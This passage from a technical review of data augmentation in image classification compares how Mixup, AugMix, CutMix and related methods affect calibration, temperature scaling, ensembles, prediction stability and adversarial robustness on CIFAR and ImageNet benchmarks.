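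NeSCal lowers the ECE in four of the five cases but leaves the networks heavily overconfident. Focal loss lowers the ECE much further. Accuracy changes little on the CIFAR sets and falls by more than two points on TinyImageNet, so the improvement in ECE comes from lower confidence.

Horowitz and Gal's theory suggests why smoothing has a limited effect. Suppose two neighbouring images each have an 80% chance of a correct answer, and the network gives them confidences of 90% and 70%. Averaging the predictions gives both the right confidence. If the network gives both 95%, averaging changes nothing. More generally, let $a_i$ be the true chance that the answer on image $i$ is correct and $e_i$ the error in the network's confidence. For neighbours with the same predicted class, averaging reduces the expected squared error only if

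$$(a_i-a_j)^2<\mathbb E\big[(e_i-e_j)^2\big].$$

The errors must therefore vary more between neighbours than the true chances do. Corruption tends to make a network overconfident on many similar images, and smoothing cannot remove an error they share.

### Rankings under different metrics

RMS calibration error and ECE usually rank methods alike. In Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis' results on noisy CIFAR-10 images, the two measures put all nine training methods in the same order. Under overconfidence error, TRADES moves from second worst to joint best with AugMax, because neither is overconfident and the measure does not count underconfidence. The comparison did not include Mixup, but this measure would favour it on clean images for the same reason.

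Rankings can also change when methods are compared by negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a value of about 0.1, and 0.01 gives 4.6, so NLL penalises confident mistakes heavily. Unlike the ECE, it also rewards accuracy directly. Horowitz and Gal used NLL on held-out clean images to choose the settings for every method, partly because strong smoothing can lower the ECE while making predictions less accurate.

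On corrupted TinyImageNet images, focal loss has a lower ECE than NeSCal (13.9% against 17.2%) but a worse NLL (4.03 against 3.94). With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100-C, label smoothing also has a lower ECE than NeSCal (16.5% against 18.6%) but a slightly worse NLL (2.45 against 2.44). On CIFAR-10-C with the same network, NeSCal does slightly worse than the usual loss on both measures.

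## Augmentation combined with temperature scaling or ensembles

Most of the calibration results so far are for networks whose confidence was not corrected after training. A developer can also correct the confidence with temperature scaling, which takes much less work than retraining, or average the predictions of several networks in an ensemble. An augmentation method that improves calibration in a single, uncorrected network may add nothing, or even do harm, when combined with either technique.

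### Temperature scaling

A classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, the temperature $T$, before the conversion:

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/T)}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 spreads the probability more evenly over the classes, and a $T$ below 1 concentrates it on the top class. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Developers usually choose the $T$ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on held-out images, which are normally clean.

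The three invented networks from the discussion of higher accuracy and lower confidence can serve as an example. We assume there are only two classes, so confidence depends only on the gap between their scores. On clean images, the standard network is 95% accurate but 97% confident, which corresponds to a gap of 3.48. A temperature of 1.18 reduces the gap to about 2.9 and the confidence to 95%. The table applies each network's clean-image temperature to its corrupted images too.

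| Invented network | Temperature | Clean confidence (accuracy 95%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | Corrupted confidence (%) | Corrupted gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.18 | 97 → 95 | 70 | 90 → 87 | 20 → 17 |
| More accurate under corruption | 1.18 | 97 → 95 | 85 | 90 → 87 | 5 → 2 |
| Less confident everywhere | 0.51 | 82 → 95 | 70 | 75 → 89 | 5 → 19 |

All three are now perfectly calibrated on clean images, but the standard network is still far too confident on corrupted ones. It would need a temperature of about 2.6 on corrupted images, which would lower its confidence on clean images to 79%, so no single temperature suits both.

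Temperature scaling removes the whole calibration advantage of a network whose only difference is lower confidence on every image. Such a network is underconfident on clean images, so a temperature fitted to them raises its confidence, which makes it overconfident on corrupted images. An augmentation method should therefore keep its advantage after scaling if it makes the network more accurate on corrupted images, as AugMix does.

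Some direct evidence suggests that temperatures fitted on clean images do not carry over to corrupted ones. When Wen and colleagues applied temperature scaling to ensembles trained with a modified form of Mixup, calibration improved further on clean images but not on corrupted ones. This is in line with what Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019.

### Mixup after temperature scaling

Mixup can improve calibration in a single network when the mixing is weak. *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* tests whether it still helps after temperature scaling. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained ResNets of 18, 50, 110 and 152 layers on four datasets with three mixing strengths, giving 48 comparisons with ordinary training. Mixup had the lower expected calibration error (ECE) in 29 of them before scaling but in only seven afterwards.

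Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023), in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, found the same pattern with a ResNet-101. The table gives the ECE on clean test images, and the figures from Wang and colleagues are means over their four networks.

| ECE (%), before → after scaling | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: ordinary training | 3.6 → 0.7 | 11.8 → 2.5 | 21.5 → 1.3 |
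| Mixup, strength 0.1 | 2.5 → 1.1 | 5.2 → 1.7 | 9.1 → 1.6 |
| Mixup, strength 1.0 | 11.3 → 0.9 | 8.9 → 2.6 | 6.3 → 1.9 |
| Bouniot and colleagues: ordinary training | 4.3 → 0.6 | 14.3 → 1.8 | 4.0 → 1.6 |
| Mixup | 2.2 → 1.5 | 5.8 → 2.6 | 5.5 → 1.9 |
| Similarity Kernel Mixup | 2.2 → 0.5 | 2.2 → 1.1 | 3.0 → 1.1 |

Mixup's disadvantage after scaling is less than one percentage point in every case, and weak mixing on CIFAR-100 still does better than ordinary training. Strong mixing raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 3.6 points. In their appendix, Wang and colleagues report the NLL after scaling, which depends on accuracy as well as calibration. By that measure, strong Mixup is slightly better than ordinary training on both CIFAR sets and worse on TinyImageNet.

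Wang and colleagues blame the soft labels. They split Mixup into random noise that averages to zero and a fixed change that pulls every label towards the average label $\bar y$:

$$y_i'=\bar y+\bar\lambda\,(y_i-\bar y).$$

Here $\bar\lambda$ is the average share of the larger image in a blend, which is 0.75 when every mixing weight is equally likely. On CIFAR-10, this value gives ordinary label smoothing in which the correct class gets a probability of 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.775 and each other class gets 0.025.

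To test the explanation, they mixed only the labels or only the images. On CIFAR-100, the mean ECE after temperature scaling was 4.1% with mixed labels and 2.0% with mixed images, compared with 2.5% for ordinary training. But mixing only the images lost nearly all of Mixup's accuracy gain. Temperature scaling can undo a uniform drop in confidence, so soft labels must do some other damage. They probably make the network's confidence differ less between easy and hard images, and a single temperature cannot restore those differences.

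Their remedy blends each pair of images twice, in different proportions. If the network's scores change in proportion to the mixing, the two outputs determine the scores it would give each original image. The network can then train on these scores with ordinary labels. In their tests, the main version came within 0.2 points of Mixup's accuracy on CIFAR-100 and had a lower ECE after scaling than ordinary training. Bouniot and colleagues could not fully reproduce this advantage. In their comparison, the remedy had a higher ECE after scaling than ordinary training on both CIFAR-10 (0.9% against 0.6%) and CIFAR-100 (2.4% against 1.8%).

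Their own method, Similarity Kernel Mixup, keeps the soft labels but mixes similar images more strongly than dissimilar ones. A blend of two very different images is more likely to look like neither class, which makes its label unreliable. The method draws the mixing weight from a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to

$$\tau=\tau_{\max}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\bar d-1}{2\tau_{\text{std}}^2}\right),$$

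where $\bar d$ is the squared distance between the two images' features, divided by the average for the batch. With $\tau_{\max}=1$ and $\tau_{\text{std}}=0.25$, the usual settings, a pair at the average distance has $\tau=1$, so every weight is equally likely. At $\bar d=0.8$, $\tau$ is about 5 and most blends are close to half and half. At $\bar d=1.2$, $\tau$ is about 0.2 and most blends consist almost entirely of one image. After scaling, this method beats ordinary training on all three datasets, so soft labels do not always leave a network harder to calibrate.

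Bouniot and colleagues also tested on CIFAR-10-C, apparently without temperature scaling. Ordinary training gave an ECE of 21.8% and an accuracy of 72.4%, Mixup gave 14.3% and 77.5%, and their method gave 6.9% and 79.3%. ECE fell by more than accuracy rose, so some of the calibration gain must come from lower confidence. A temperature fitted on clean images might remove that part of the gain.

*Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) argues for calibrating during training rather than afterwards. According to the paper, later corrections can reduce overall overconfidence but often fail to calibrate precisely, because they ignore the miscalibration that comes from training on fully confident labels. It proposes augmenting the data with realistic images whose soft labels reflect how ambiguous each image is. Mixup's soft labels don't reflect how ambiguous a blend looks.

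### Overlapping classes

Chidambaram and Ge (2023) reach the opposite conclusion about Mixup in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*. They consider overlapping classes, where the same image could belong to either of two classes. If an image is equally likely to be a frog or a toad, the right prediction is 50% for each.

A network that fits every training label with high confidence will confidently answer "frog" near some of these images and "toad" near others. Raising the temperature lowers that confidence, but the theory allows the network to score "toad" no higher than "truck" when it answers "frog". The probability taken from "frog" then spreads over all the other classes. In the limit, every class gets the same probability. Chidambaram and Ge measure the resulting error by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and predicted probabilities,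 and prove that for $k$ classes it is at least of the order of

$$\left(1-\alpha-\frac1k\right)\log k,$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for none. Equal probabilities give a divergence of ln 5, or 1.6, from the correct 50–50 answer with ten classes, and ln 500, or 6.2, with 1,000 classes. The result holds even if the temperature is fitted using the true probabilities.

With Mixup, the network also trains on points between the images, where it has to divide its probability between the overlapping classes. Chidambaram and Ge prove that the error then stays below a constant, however many classes there are. For images with $d$ pixel values, the proof requires blending $d+1$ images at a time, or 3,073 on CIFAR. They conjecture that blending two is enough in practice.

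One experiment tested ordinary Mixup with a ResNeXt-50 and made classes overlap by giving some training images the label of a paired class. SVHN contains photographs of house-number digits.

| ECE after scaling (%), ordinary training → Mixup | No labels changed | 25% changed | 50% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 22.6 → 6.7 | 35.4 → 8.9 | 55.4 → 16.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.7 → 6.8 | 48.9 → 6.4 | 58.5 → 6.2 |
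| SVHN | 7.0 → 7.8 | 20.7 → 9.5 | 48.0 → 12.0 |

The comparison with Wang and colleagues is clearest on CIFAR-10 with no labels changed. After scaling, ordinary training has an ECE of 22.6% in Chidambaram and Ge's experiments and 0.7% in those of Wang and colleagues. The difference is probably due mainly to how the networks were trained. Chidambaram and Ge trained until the network fitted every training image, without the data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights) that usually limit overconfidence. They give this as the reason earlier work found temperature scaling more effective. Their network's confidence was close to 100%, so an ECE of 23% before scaling implies an accuracy of about 77%. Wang and colleagues used weight decay, and their networks with ordinary training were about 95% accurate.

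The temperatures also appear to be poorly fitted. A high enough temperature gives every class nearly the same probability, for an NLL of about 4.6 (ln 100) on CIFAR-100. A well-chosen temperature should do at least about as well, yet the ordinary network's NLL after scaling is 5.5. In a simulation with two heavily overlapping classes, the NLL after scaling is 4.3, while equal probabilities would give 0.7. Scaling lowered the NLL by about 9% in all nine cases in the table, roughly the effect of a fixed temperature of 1.1. The search for the best temperature may therefore have stopped too early.

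This does not affect the theorem, but it means the experiments overstate Mixup's advantage. For a well-regularised network on data with reliable labels, the results of Wang and colleagues are the better guide. Mixup is more likely to help when labels are ambiguous or often wrong and the network has memorised them. Neither paper tests temperature-scaled networks on corrupted images.

### Ensembles and underconfidence

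Ensembles also lower confidence. Suppose one network gives "frog" a probability of 90% and "toad" 10%, and another gives them 30% and 70%. The networks' average confidence is 80%, but averaging their predictions gives frog only 60%. An ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members, while its accuracy is usually higher than theirs. Both effects help when the members are overconfident. Members trained with strong Mixup are already underconfident on clean images, so averaging their predictions makes calibration worse.

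Wen and colleagues found this with three kinds of ensemble, using a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR. A deep ensemble consists of four separately trained networks. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network 20 times with different parts switched off at random. BatchEnsemble is a cheaper design in which four members share a weight matrix $W$ in each layer. Member $k$ multiplies it, entry by entry, by its own small adjustment:

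$$W_k=W\circ r_k s_k^{\top}.$$

The vectors $r_k$ and $s_k$ hold far fewer numbers than $W$, so the extra members take little memory. With BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-10, Mixup raised clean accuracy from 96.2% to 97.0% but raised the ECE from 1.8% to 6.4%. On CIFAR-100, the ECE rose from 2.8% to 9.7%. On ImageNet, the ECE of a ResNet-50 BatchEnsemble rose only from 2.0% to 2.1%.

If soft labels are the cause, label smoothing should do the same harm without any blending of images. Wen and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 ensembles with increasing amounts of label smoothing, and ECE rose for all three kinds of ensemble, especially once smoothing moved 20% or more of the probability to other classes.

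Corruption reverses the effect, because the networks become overconfident as severity rises and the low confidence of a Mixup ensemble starts to help. Averaged over all severities, Mixup lowered BatchEnsemble's ECE from 12.9% to 9.3% on CIFAR-10-C and from 19.1% to 8.8% on CIFAR-100-C. It also raised accuracy from 77.5% to 80.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 54.1% to 59.3% on CIFAR-100-C.

### Applying Mixup class by class

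Networks tend to be more overconfident on some classes than on others. Wen and colleagues therefore introduced CAMixup, which applies Mixup only where confidence is too high. After each pass through the training data, it measures accuracy and average confidence for each class on 2,500 held-out images. In the next pass, it applies Mixup to images of class $i$ only if

$$\mathrm{Acc}(C_i)\le\mathrm{Conf}(C_i).$$

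For example, if the network is 98% accurate and 95% confident on ships, ships get only standard augmentation. If it is 91% accurate and 94% confident on cats, cats get Mixup. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, cars and ships received Mixup in fewer than 10% of the 250 passes, while cats and dogs received it in more than 80%.

The table compares CAMixup with the alternatives, including AugMix, which alters images but leaves their labels unchanged.

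| ECE (%), clean → corrupted | CIFAR-10, BatchEnsemble | CIFAR-10, deep ensemble | CIFAR-100, BatchEnsemble | CIFAR-100, deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 1.8 → 12.9 | 0.8 → 9.8 | 2.8 → 19.1 | 2.1 → 13.8 |
| Mixup | 6.4 → 9.3 | 6.2 → 8.0 | 9.7 → 8.8 | 9.4 → 8.9 |
| CAMixup | 1.2 → 9.7 | 1.9 → 4.4 | 2.3 → 8.9 | 5.2 → 8.6 |
| AugMix | 1.0 → 2.6 | 0.6 → 3.3 | 3.0 → 7.1 | 5.1 → 6.7 |
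| AugMix and Mixup | 1.7 → 2.8 | 2.7 → 4.3 | 4.2 → 4.8 | 6.9 → 7.6 |
| AugMix and CAMixup | 0.5 → 2.4 | 1.9 → 4.7 | 2.4 → 4.4 | 5.3 → 5.9 |

With BatchEnsemble, CAMixup removes Mixup's harm to calibration on clean images, keeps most of its benefit on corrupted ones and lowers clean accuracy by at most 0.1 points. On ImageNet, it reduced the ECE from 2.1% with Mixup to 1.5%. The paper's headline ECEs of 0.4% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on CIFAR-10-C come from combining AugMix and CAMixup with BatchEnsemble. Most of the low calibration error on CIFAR-10-C is due to AugMix, which reaches 2.6% without mixing labels.

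CAMixup is less successful with deep ensembles. It still leaves their clean ECE more than twice as high as with standard augmentation, and on CIFAR-10 AugMix alone works best. One possible reason is that CAMixup switches Mixup on or off for a whole class, although some images in a class are much easier to recognise than others. Wen and colleagues also tried applying Mixup only to the individual images that the network had most often learned and then forgotten during training. This improved most results on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100.

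### AugMix in ensembles

AugMix improves the calibration of both kinds of ensemble on corrupted images. Wen and colleagues conclude that methods which leave labels unchanged cause no calibration problem when combined with ensembles. But in their results for deep ensembles on CIFAR-100, AugMix raises the ECE on clean images from 2.1% to 5.1%. AugMix's consistency loss might also lower confidence on clean images, but the ECE alone is not enough to tell whether these ensembles are underconfident.

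Stickland and Murray (2020), in *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, tried to make ensembles better calibrated by training each member differently. They used a ResNeXt-29 BatchEnsemble with four members and applied the same augmentation to each member at a different strength. With AugMix, for example, the members trained at strengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead of all at 3, and without the consistency loss. They also tested stochastic depth, which randomly skips parts of the network during training, and small adversarial changes to the images.

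| ECE (%), same strengths → different strengths | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 4.4 → 4.3 | 10.7 → 10.2 |
| Adversarial changes | 14.3 → 13.2 | 19.9 → 18.9 |
| Stochastic depth | 15.6 → 14.2 | 28.7 → 24.7 |

Varying the strength lowers the ECE in all six cases, but only very slightly with AugMix. The larger reductions partly offset an increase in ECE caused by the method itself. A BatchEnsemble with only flips and crops had an ECE of 13.2% on CIFAR-10-C and 19.9% on CIFAR-100-C, so stochastic depth gives a higher ECE than no extra method, even with varied strengths. Accuracy showed no consistent change.

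In these experiments, the choice of augmentation affected calibration much more than the use of an ensemble. On CIFAR-10-C, a single network trained with flips and crops had an ECE of 13.5%, compared with 13.2% for the BatchEnsemble, while adding AugMix to the ensemble lowered its ECE to between 4% and 5%. The ensemble did help on clean CIFAR-100 images, where Stickland and Murray found an ECE of 7.4% for a single AugMix network and 5.0% for the BatchEnsemble.

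## Prediction consistency and adversarial robustness

Data augmentation helps a classifier give the same answer when a scene changes slightly between video frames, as when the light shifts or the camera moves. It helps far less against adversarial attacks, in which an attacker makes the answer wrong by changing the image too slightly for people to notice.

### Changes that nobody chose

Hendrycks and colleagues measured flip probability on the slowly changing sequences of CIFAR-10-P, using the same four networks as in their calibration tests.

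| Mean of four networks (%) | Clean error | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Cutout | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| CutMix | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Mixup | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| AutoAugment, reduced | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Adversarial training | 17.3 | 2.2 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 1.6 |

At these rates, the prediction changes about 1.3 times in a sequence of 31 frames with standard augmentation and about 0.5 times with AugMix. AugMix has the lowest flip probability on all four networks. Cutout and CutMix lower the clean error but make predictions less consistent, and they also raise the error on CIFAR-10-C.

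Adversarial training has the second-lowest flip probability, but its networks misclassify more than three times as many clean images as standard networks. Flip probability has to be read alongside accuracy, because a classifier that gives every image the same label never changes its prediction. AugMix cuts the flip probability by more than half while clean error stays about the same.

On ImageNet-P, AugMix lowered the mean flip rate of a ResNet-50 from 57.2 to 37.4. These rates are percentages of AlexNet's flip rate. When images are gradually scaled, the standard network's prediction changes between neighbouring frames about 11.5% of the time (a relative rate of 49), compared with about 7.8% with AugMix (33).

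The next table compares AugMix with three alternatives. The random policy is again AugMix without blending or the consistency loss. Patch Uniform adds uniform noise inside a random patch. Hendrycks and colleagues used it in place of Patch Gaussian, whose noise is one of the test corruptions, and tuned it over 30 settings. MaxBlur pooling changes the network instead of the images. It smooths the signals in the pooling layers, which reduce resolution.

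| ResNet-50, flip rate | Standard | Random policy | Patch Uniform | MaxBlur pooling | AugMix | AugMix and stylised images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all ten | 57.2 | 52.2 | 45.3 | 51.2 | 37.4 | 38.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 57 | 53 | 32 | 52 | 46 | 45 |
| Shot noise | 55 | 46 | 25 | 51 | 41 | 40 |
| Motion blur | 62 | 53 | 50 | 59 | 30 | 30 |
| Zoom blur | 65 | 63 | 52 | 63 | 47 | 54 |
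| Snow | 66 | 59 | 54 | 57 | 38 | 32 |
| Brightness | 65 | 57 | 57 | 64 | 46 | 48 |
| Translation | 43 | 42 | 40 | 34 | 25 | 27 |
| Rotation | 53 | 48 | 48 | 43 | 32 | 35 |
| Tilt | 57 | 54 | 49 | 49 | 35 | 38 |
| Scaling | 49 | 47 | 46 | 40 | 33 | 39 |

Patch Uniform clearly beats AugMix on both kinds of noise (32 against 46 on Gaussian noise) but loses on the other eight perturbations, by the most on motion blur (50 against 30). It averages 49.5 on those eight, compared with 35.8 for AugMix and 57.5 for the standard network. Patch Uniform might still be the better choice for a fixed camera in poor light, where the images vary mainly in grain.

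Two of the perturbations, translation and rotation, are also among AugMix's training operations. This does not inflate the average, because the flip rate falls by about 20 points with or without them. Training on a perturbation also does not guarantee consistent predictions under it. Standard augmentation shifts the training images through random crops, yet the standard network still has a flip rate of 43 on translation.

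Adding stylised images to AugMix training lowers mean corruption error but slightly raises the mean flip rate, mainly because predictions flip more often under zoom blur and scaling. A method can therefore make a network more accurate on corrupted images without making its predictions more consistent.

Most of AugMix's gain in prediction stability on ImageNet probably comes from its consistency loss, which penalises differences between predictions for the clean and augmented versions of an image. The random augmentation policy accounts for only 5 points of the 20-point reduction in flip rate. In the later PixMix comparison, which left out the consistency loss, AugMix lowered the flip rate by only about five points, though those networks also started from pretrained weights. On CIFAR-10, AugMix without the loss still halved the flip probability, so the loss seems to matter less for small images.

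### How an attacker searches

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual simple attack. It starts from a random change $\delta$ within the budget $\epsilon$. It then computes, for each pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would raise the classifier's loss $\mathcal L$, and moves every pixel a small step $\alpha$ in that direction:

$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{proj}_{\epsilon}\Big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\mathcal L(f(x+\delta),y)\big)\Big).$$

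The projection cuts back any change that exceeds the budget. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.60, the budget is 0.03, the step is 0.01 and the change starts at zero. If lightening the pixel keeps raising the loss, its brightness moves to 0.61, 0.62 and 0.63, and stays there.

PGD works only if the gradient leads towards an error. Some networks have gradients that are nearly zero or point the wrong way even though there are errors close to the input, a problem known as gradient masking. PGD then misses these errors, and the network looks more robust than it is.

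AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, guards against this by running four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that need no tuning, the third looks for the smallest change to the image that causes an error, and the fourth searches at random without using gradients. A network counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

### Augmented networks under attack

Amerehi and Healy (2024), in *Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness*, tested the same augmentation methods with both PGD and AutoAttack. Their own method, label augmentation, gives the network an extra output for each type of training transformation. If $y$ is the ordinary label and $z$ marks the transformation, the new label is

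$$\tilde y=\big[(1-\delta)\,y,\;\delta z\big],$$

where $\delta$ is now a random number between 0.05 and 0.1. With $\delta=0.08$, the label of a frog with added noise is 92% frog and 8% noise. At test time, the extra outputs play no part.

The table gives errors for a Wide ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Both attacks have a budget of 0.03, and PGD takes 40 steps. The version of label augmentation in the fifth row uses plasma noise, a colour shift and a brightness adjustment.

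| Error (%) | Clean | CIFAR-10-C | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 9.6 | 22.7 | 77.1 | 86.1 |
| Mixup | 10.4 | 21.6 | 62.6 | 86.9 |
| AugMix | 9.4 | 17.0 | 77.9 | 84.3 |
| AutoAugment | 8.3 | 17.9 | 80.5 | 84.6 |
| Label augmentation | 8.1 | 16.8 | 37.8 | 75.9 |
| AugMix with label augmentation | 9.5 | 22.8 | 48.4 | 74.2 |
| Adversarial training, one step | 10.3 | 21.0 | 68.0 | 82.2 |
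| Adversarial training, ten steps | 25.1 | 42.6 | 71.0 | 91.5 |

Mixup appears to help under PGD, lowering the error by more than 14 points, but the gain disappears under AutoAttack. AugMix and AutoAugment lower the error on corrupted images by about five points but offer almost no protection against attacks. Their AutoAttack errors are less than two points below the standard network's, and Amerehi and Healy do not estimate how much these figures vary between runs. On CIFAR-100, all three methods have AutoAttack errors above 92%. PixMix and IPMix also seemed to reduce the error under attack, but those results come from a simple attack and may not hold under a stronger one.

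Label augmentation cuts the error by 39 points under PGD but by only 10, about a quarter as much, under AutoAttack. Ordinary label smoothing, which adds no outputs, similarly lowers the PGD error from 77.1% to 56.6% but the AutoAttack error only to 84.2%. Mixup and label augmentation also soften the labels. Soft labels probably make the gradient less useful to PGD without removing most of the errors that a stronger attack can find.

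Amerehi and Healy conclude that label augmentation can outperform adversarial training, but their adversarial training is a poor baseline. Its budget of 0.3 is ten times that of the attacks in the table and lets every pixel change by almost a third of the range from black to white. Adversarial training does far better with a suitable budget. An adversarially trained Wide ResNet-28-10 from 2021 had an error of about 46% against a similar set of attacks with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), while the lowest error for label augmentation, with seven types of training transformation, is 72.1%.

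### Adding augmentation to adversarial training

Augmentation on its own gives little protection, but it can still improve a network that trains on attacked images. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, studied this case. Adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low under the worst change within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

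An attack such as PGD approximates the inner maximum at every training step. Rebuffi and colleagues used ten attack steps with TRADES, which penalises any difference between the predictions on the clean and attacked versions of an image.

Adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images (robust accuracy) starts to fall partway through training while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Three studies from 2020 found no benefit from any augmentation beyond random crops, even though augmentation should reduce overfitting. Rice and colleagues, for example, found that Cutout and Mixup slowed the decline in robust accuracy but did not raise its peak, so stopping training early worked just as well.

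Rebuffi and colleagues got a benefit by combining augmentation with weight averaging. Alongside the network's weights $\theta$, they keep a running average $\theta'$ and use it for testing:

$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\theta'+(1-\tau)\theta.$$

With $\tau=0.999$, each step replaces a thousandth of the average, so the average mostly reflects the last thousand or so steps, about ten passes through CIFAR-10. The next table shows the robust accuracy of a Wide ResNet-28-10 with and without averaging, against AutoAttack and a similar attack, both with a budget of 8/255.

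| Robust accuracy (%) | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 42.3 | 49.7 |
| Random crops | 53.7 | 54.4 |
| CutMix | 52.5 | 57.5 |

Without averaging, CutMix is slightly worse than random crops, which explains the earlier negative results. With averaging, it is three points better.

According to Rebuffi and colleagues, weight averaging works like an ensemble of snapshots from a single training run. An ensemble gains most when its members are equally good but make different mistakes. With CutMix, robust accuracy stays level late in training, but the mistakes change. Of the 10,000 test images, each of three snapshots misclassified an average of 888 that the other two got right. With random crops, the later snapshots are worse, so including too many of them lowers the averaged model's robust accuracy. Robust accuracy kept rising with CutMix as the averaging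 memory got longer, but with crops it peaked at a much shorter memory, $\tau=0.9925$.

Averaging helps most when there is no augmentation, where it adds 7.5 points. This does not fit the account well, because robust overfitting should be severe there. Averaging may help more when there is more room for improvement.

The gain from CutMix appeared on other networks and datasets. All the results below use weight averaging.

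| Accuracy (%), random crops → CutMix | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 83.1 → 80.6 | 50.5 → 52.3 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 84.3 → 86.1 | 54.4 → 57.5 |
| Wide ResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 86.0 → 87.3 | 57.2 → 60.1 |
| Wide ResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 59.7 → 65.8 | 30.6 → 33.2 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, SVHN | 92.9 → 94.5 | 56.8 → 57.3 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, TinyImageNet | 53.3 → 53.7 | 21.8 → 23.8 |

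The ResNet-18 loses clean accuracy, perhaps because a small network already fits the attacked images poorly. The gain is smallest on SVHN. Rebuffi and colleagues consider CutMix a poor match for this dataset because its photographs often show several digits.

Mixup raised robust accuracy by only 0.9 points, compared with 3.1 for CutMix. On CIFAR-10-C, by contrast, Mixup lowers the error and CutMix does not. Mixup worked best at a strength of 0.2, which leaves most images nearly unmixed, while CutMix worked best with large patches, 20 pixels wide in a 32-pixel image. Rebuffi and colleagues suspect that adversarial training needs augmentation that preserves fine local detail. CutMix keeps detail intact inside and outside the patch, while Mixup's blending disturbs it across the whole image. Consistent with this, posterizing and inverting colours reduced robust accuracy.

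Extra images also reduce robust overfitting, which disappeared when Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 outside photographs with labels assigned by a model. Generated images can do the same without outside data. An earlier version of the work, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), combined augmentation with images from generative models and reached 64.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about four points above the best result with CutMix alone.

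### Adversarial training and corruptions

Adversarial training could also help with changes that no attacker designed, since a network that withstands the worst small change should withstand milder ones. Researchers disagree about how far this holds for corruptions, which often alter an image much more than an attack does. Amerehi and Healy cite Ford and colleagues (2019) and Kireev and colleagues (2022) for a positive link between adversarial and corruption robustness, and Laugros and colleagues (2019) for the view that the two are independent.

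In the AugMix paper, adversarial training lowered the mean error of the four networks only from 29.0% to 27.2% on CIFAR-10-C and from 55.6% to 55.2% on CIFAR-100-C. On CIFAR-100-C, it lowered the DenseNet's error by four points but raised the error of the Wide ResNet and the ResNeXt. The effect also varies by corruption. In the frequency experiments, adversarial training showed much the same pattern as training with Gaussian noise, and performance fell on low-frequency corruptions.

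The small average gain on CIFAR-10-C hides two large effects that nearly cancel:

| CIFAR-10, mean of four networks (%) | Clean error | Added by corruption | Error, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 5.4 | 23.6 | 29.0 |
| Adversarial training | 17.3 | 9.9 | 27.2 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 7.4 | 12.5 |

Adversarial training cuts the error that corruption adds by more than half, but it raises the clean error by almost 12 points. A weaker attack in training, with a smaller perturbation budget, could give a better result on corrupted images. To illustrate with invented proportions, suppose that a smaller budget brought half of the benefit and a quarter of the increase in clean error. The clean error would be 8.4% and corruption would add 16.8 points, for a total of about 25%, which is lower than the total for either the standard or the adversarially trained networks.

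Very large budgets clearly do harm. The error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 22.7% to 42.6% with Amerehi and Healy's budget of 0.3 and ten attack steps. But even in the hypothetical case above, adversarial training would still do much worse than AugMix. It also takes about ten times as long as ordinary training, according to Hendrycks and colleagues.

### Clean, attacked and corrupted images together

In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) varied the augmentation within several kinds of adversarial training and tested every network on clean, attacked and corrupted images. They trained a Wide ResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 three times in each configuration and attacked it using AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. The table covers plain adversarial training and two later methods. IKL-AT uses a modified KL divergence to compare predictions, and TRADES-EMFF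 adds a measure of uncertainty based on several sets of features.

| Accuracy (%), attacked / corrupted | Plain | IKL-AT | TRADES-EMFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic augmentation | 51.6 / 76.1 | 56.2 / 76.7 | 50.4 / 76.0 |
| Cutout | 52.1 / 75.3 | 55.9 / 74.3 | 51.8 / 78.1 |
| AutoAugment | 50.7 / 75.7 | 55.9 / 78.2 | 51.2 / 81.4 |
| AugMix | 52.2 / 76.9 | 55.4 / 76.2 | 49.9 / 76.8 |

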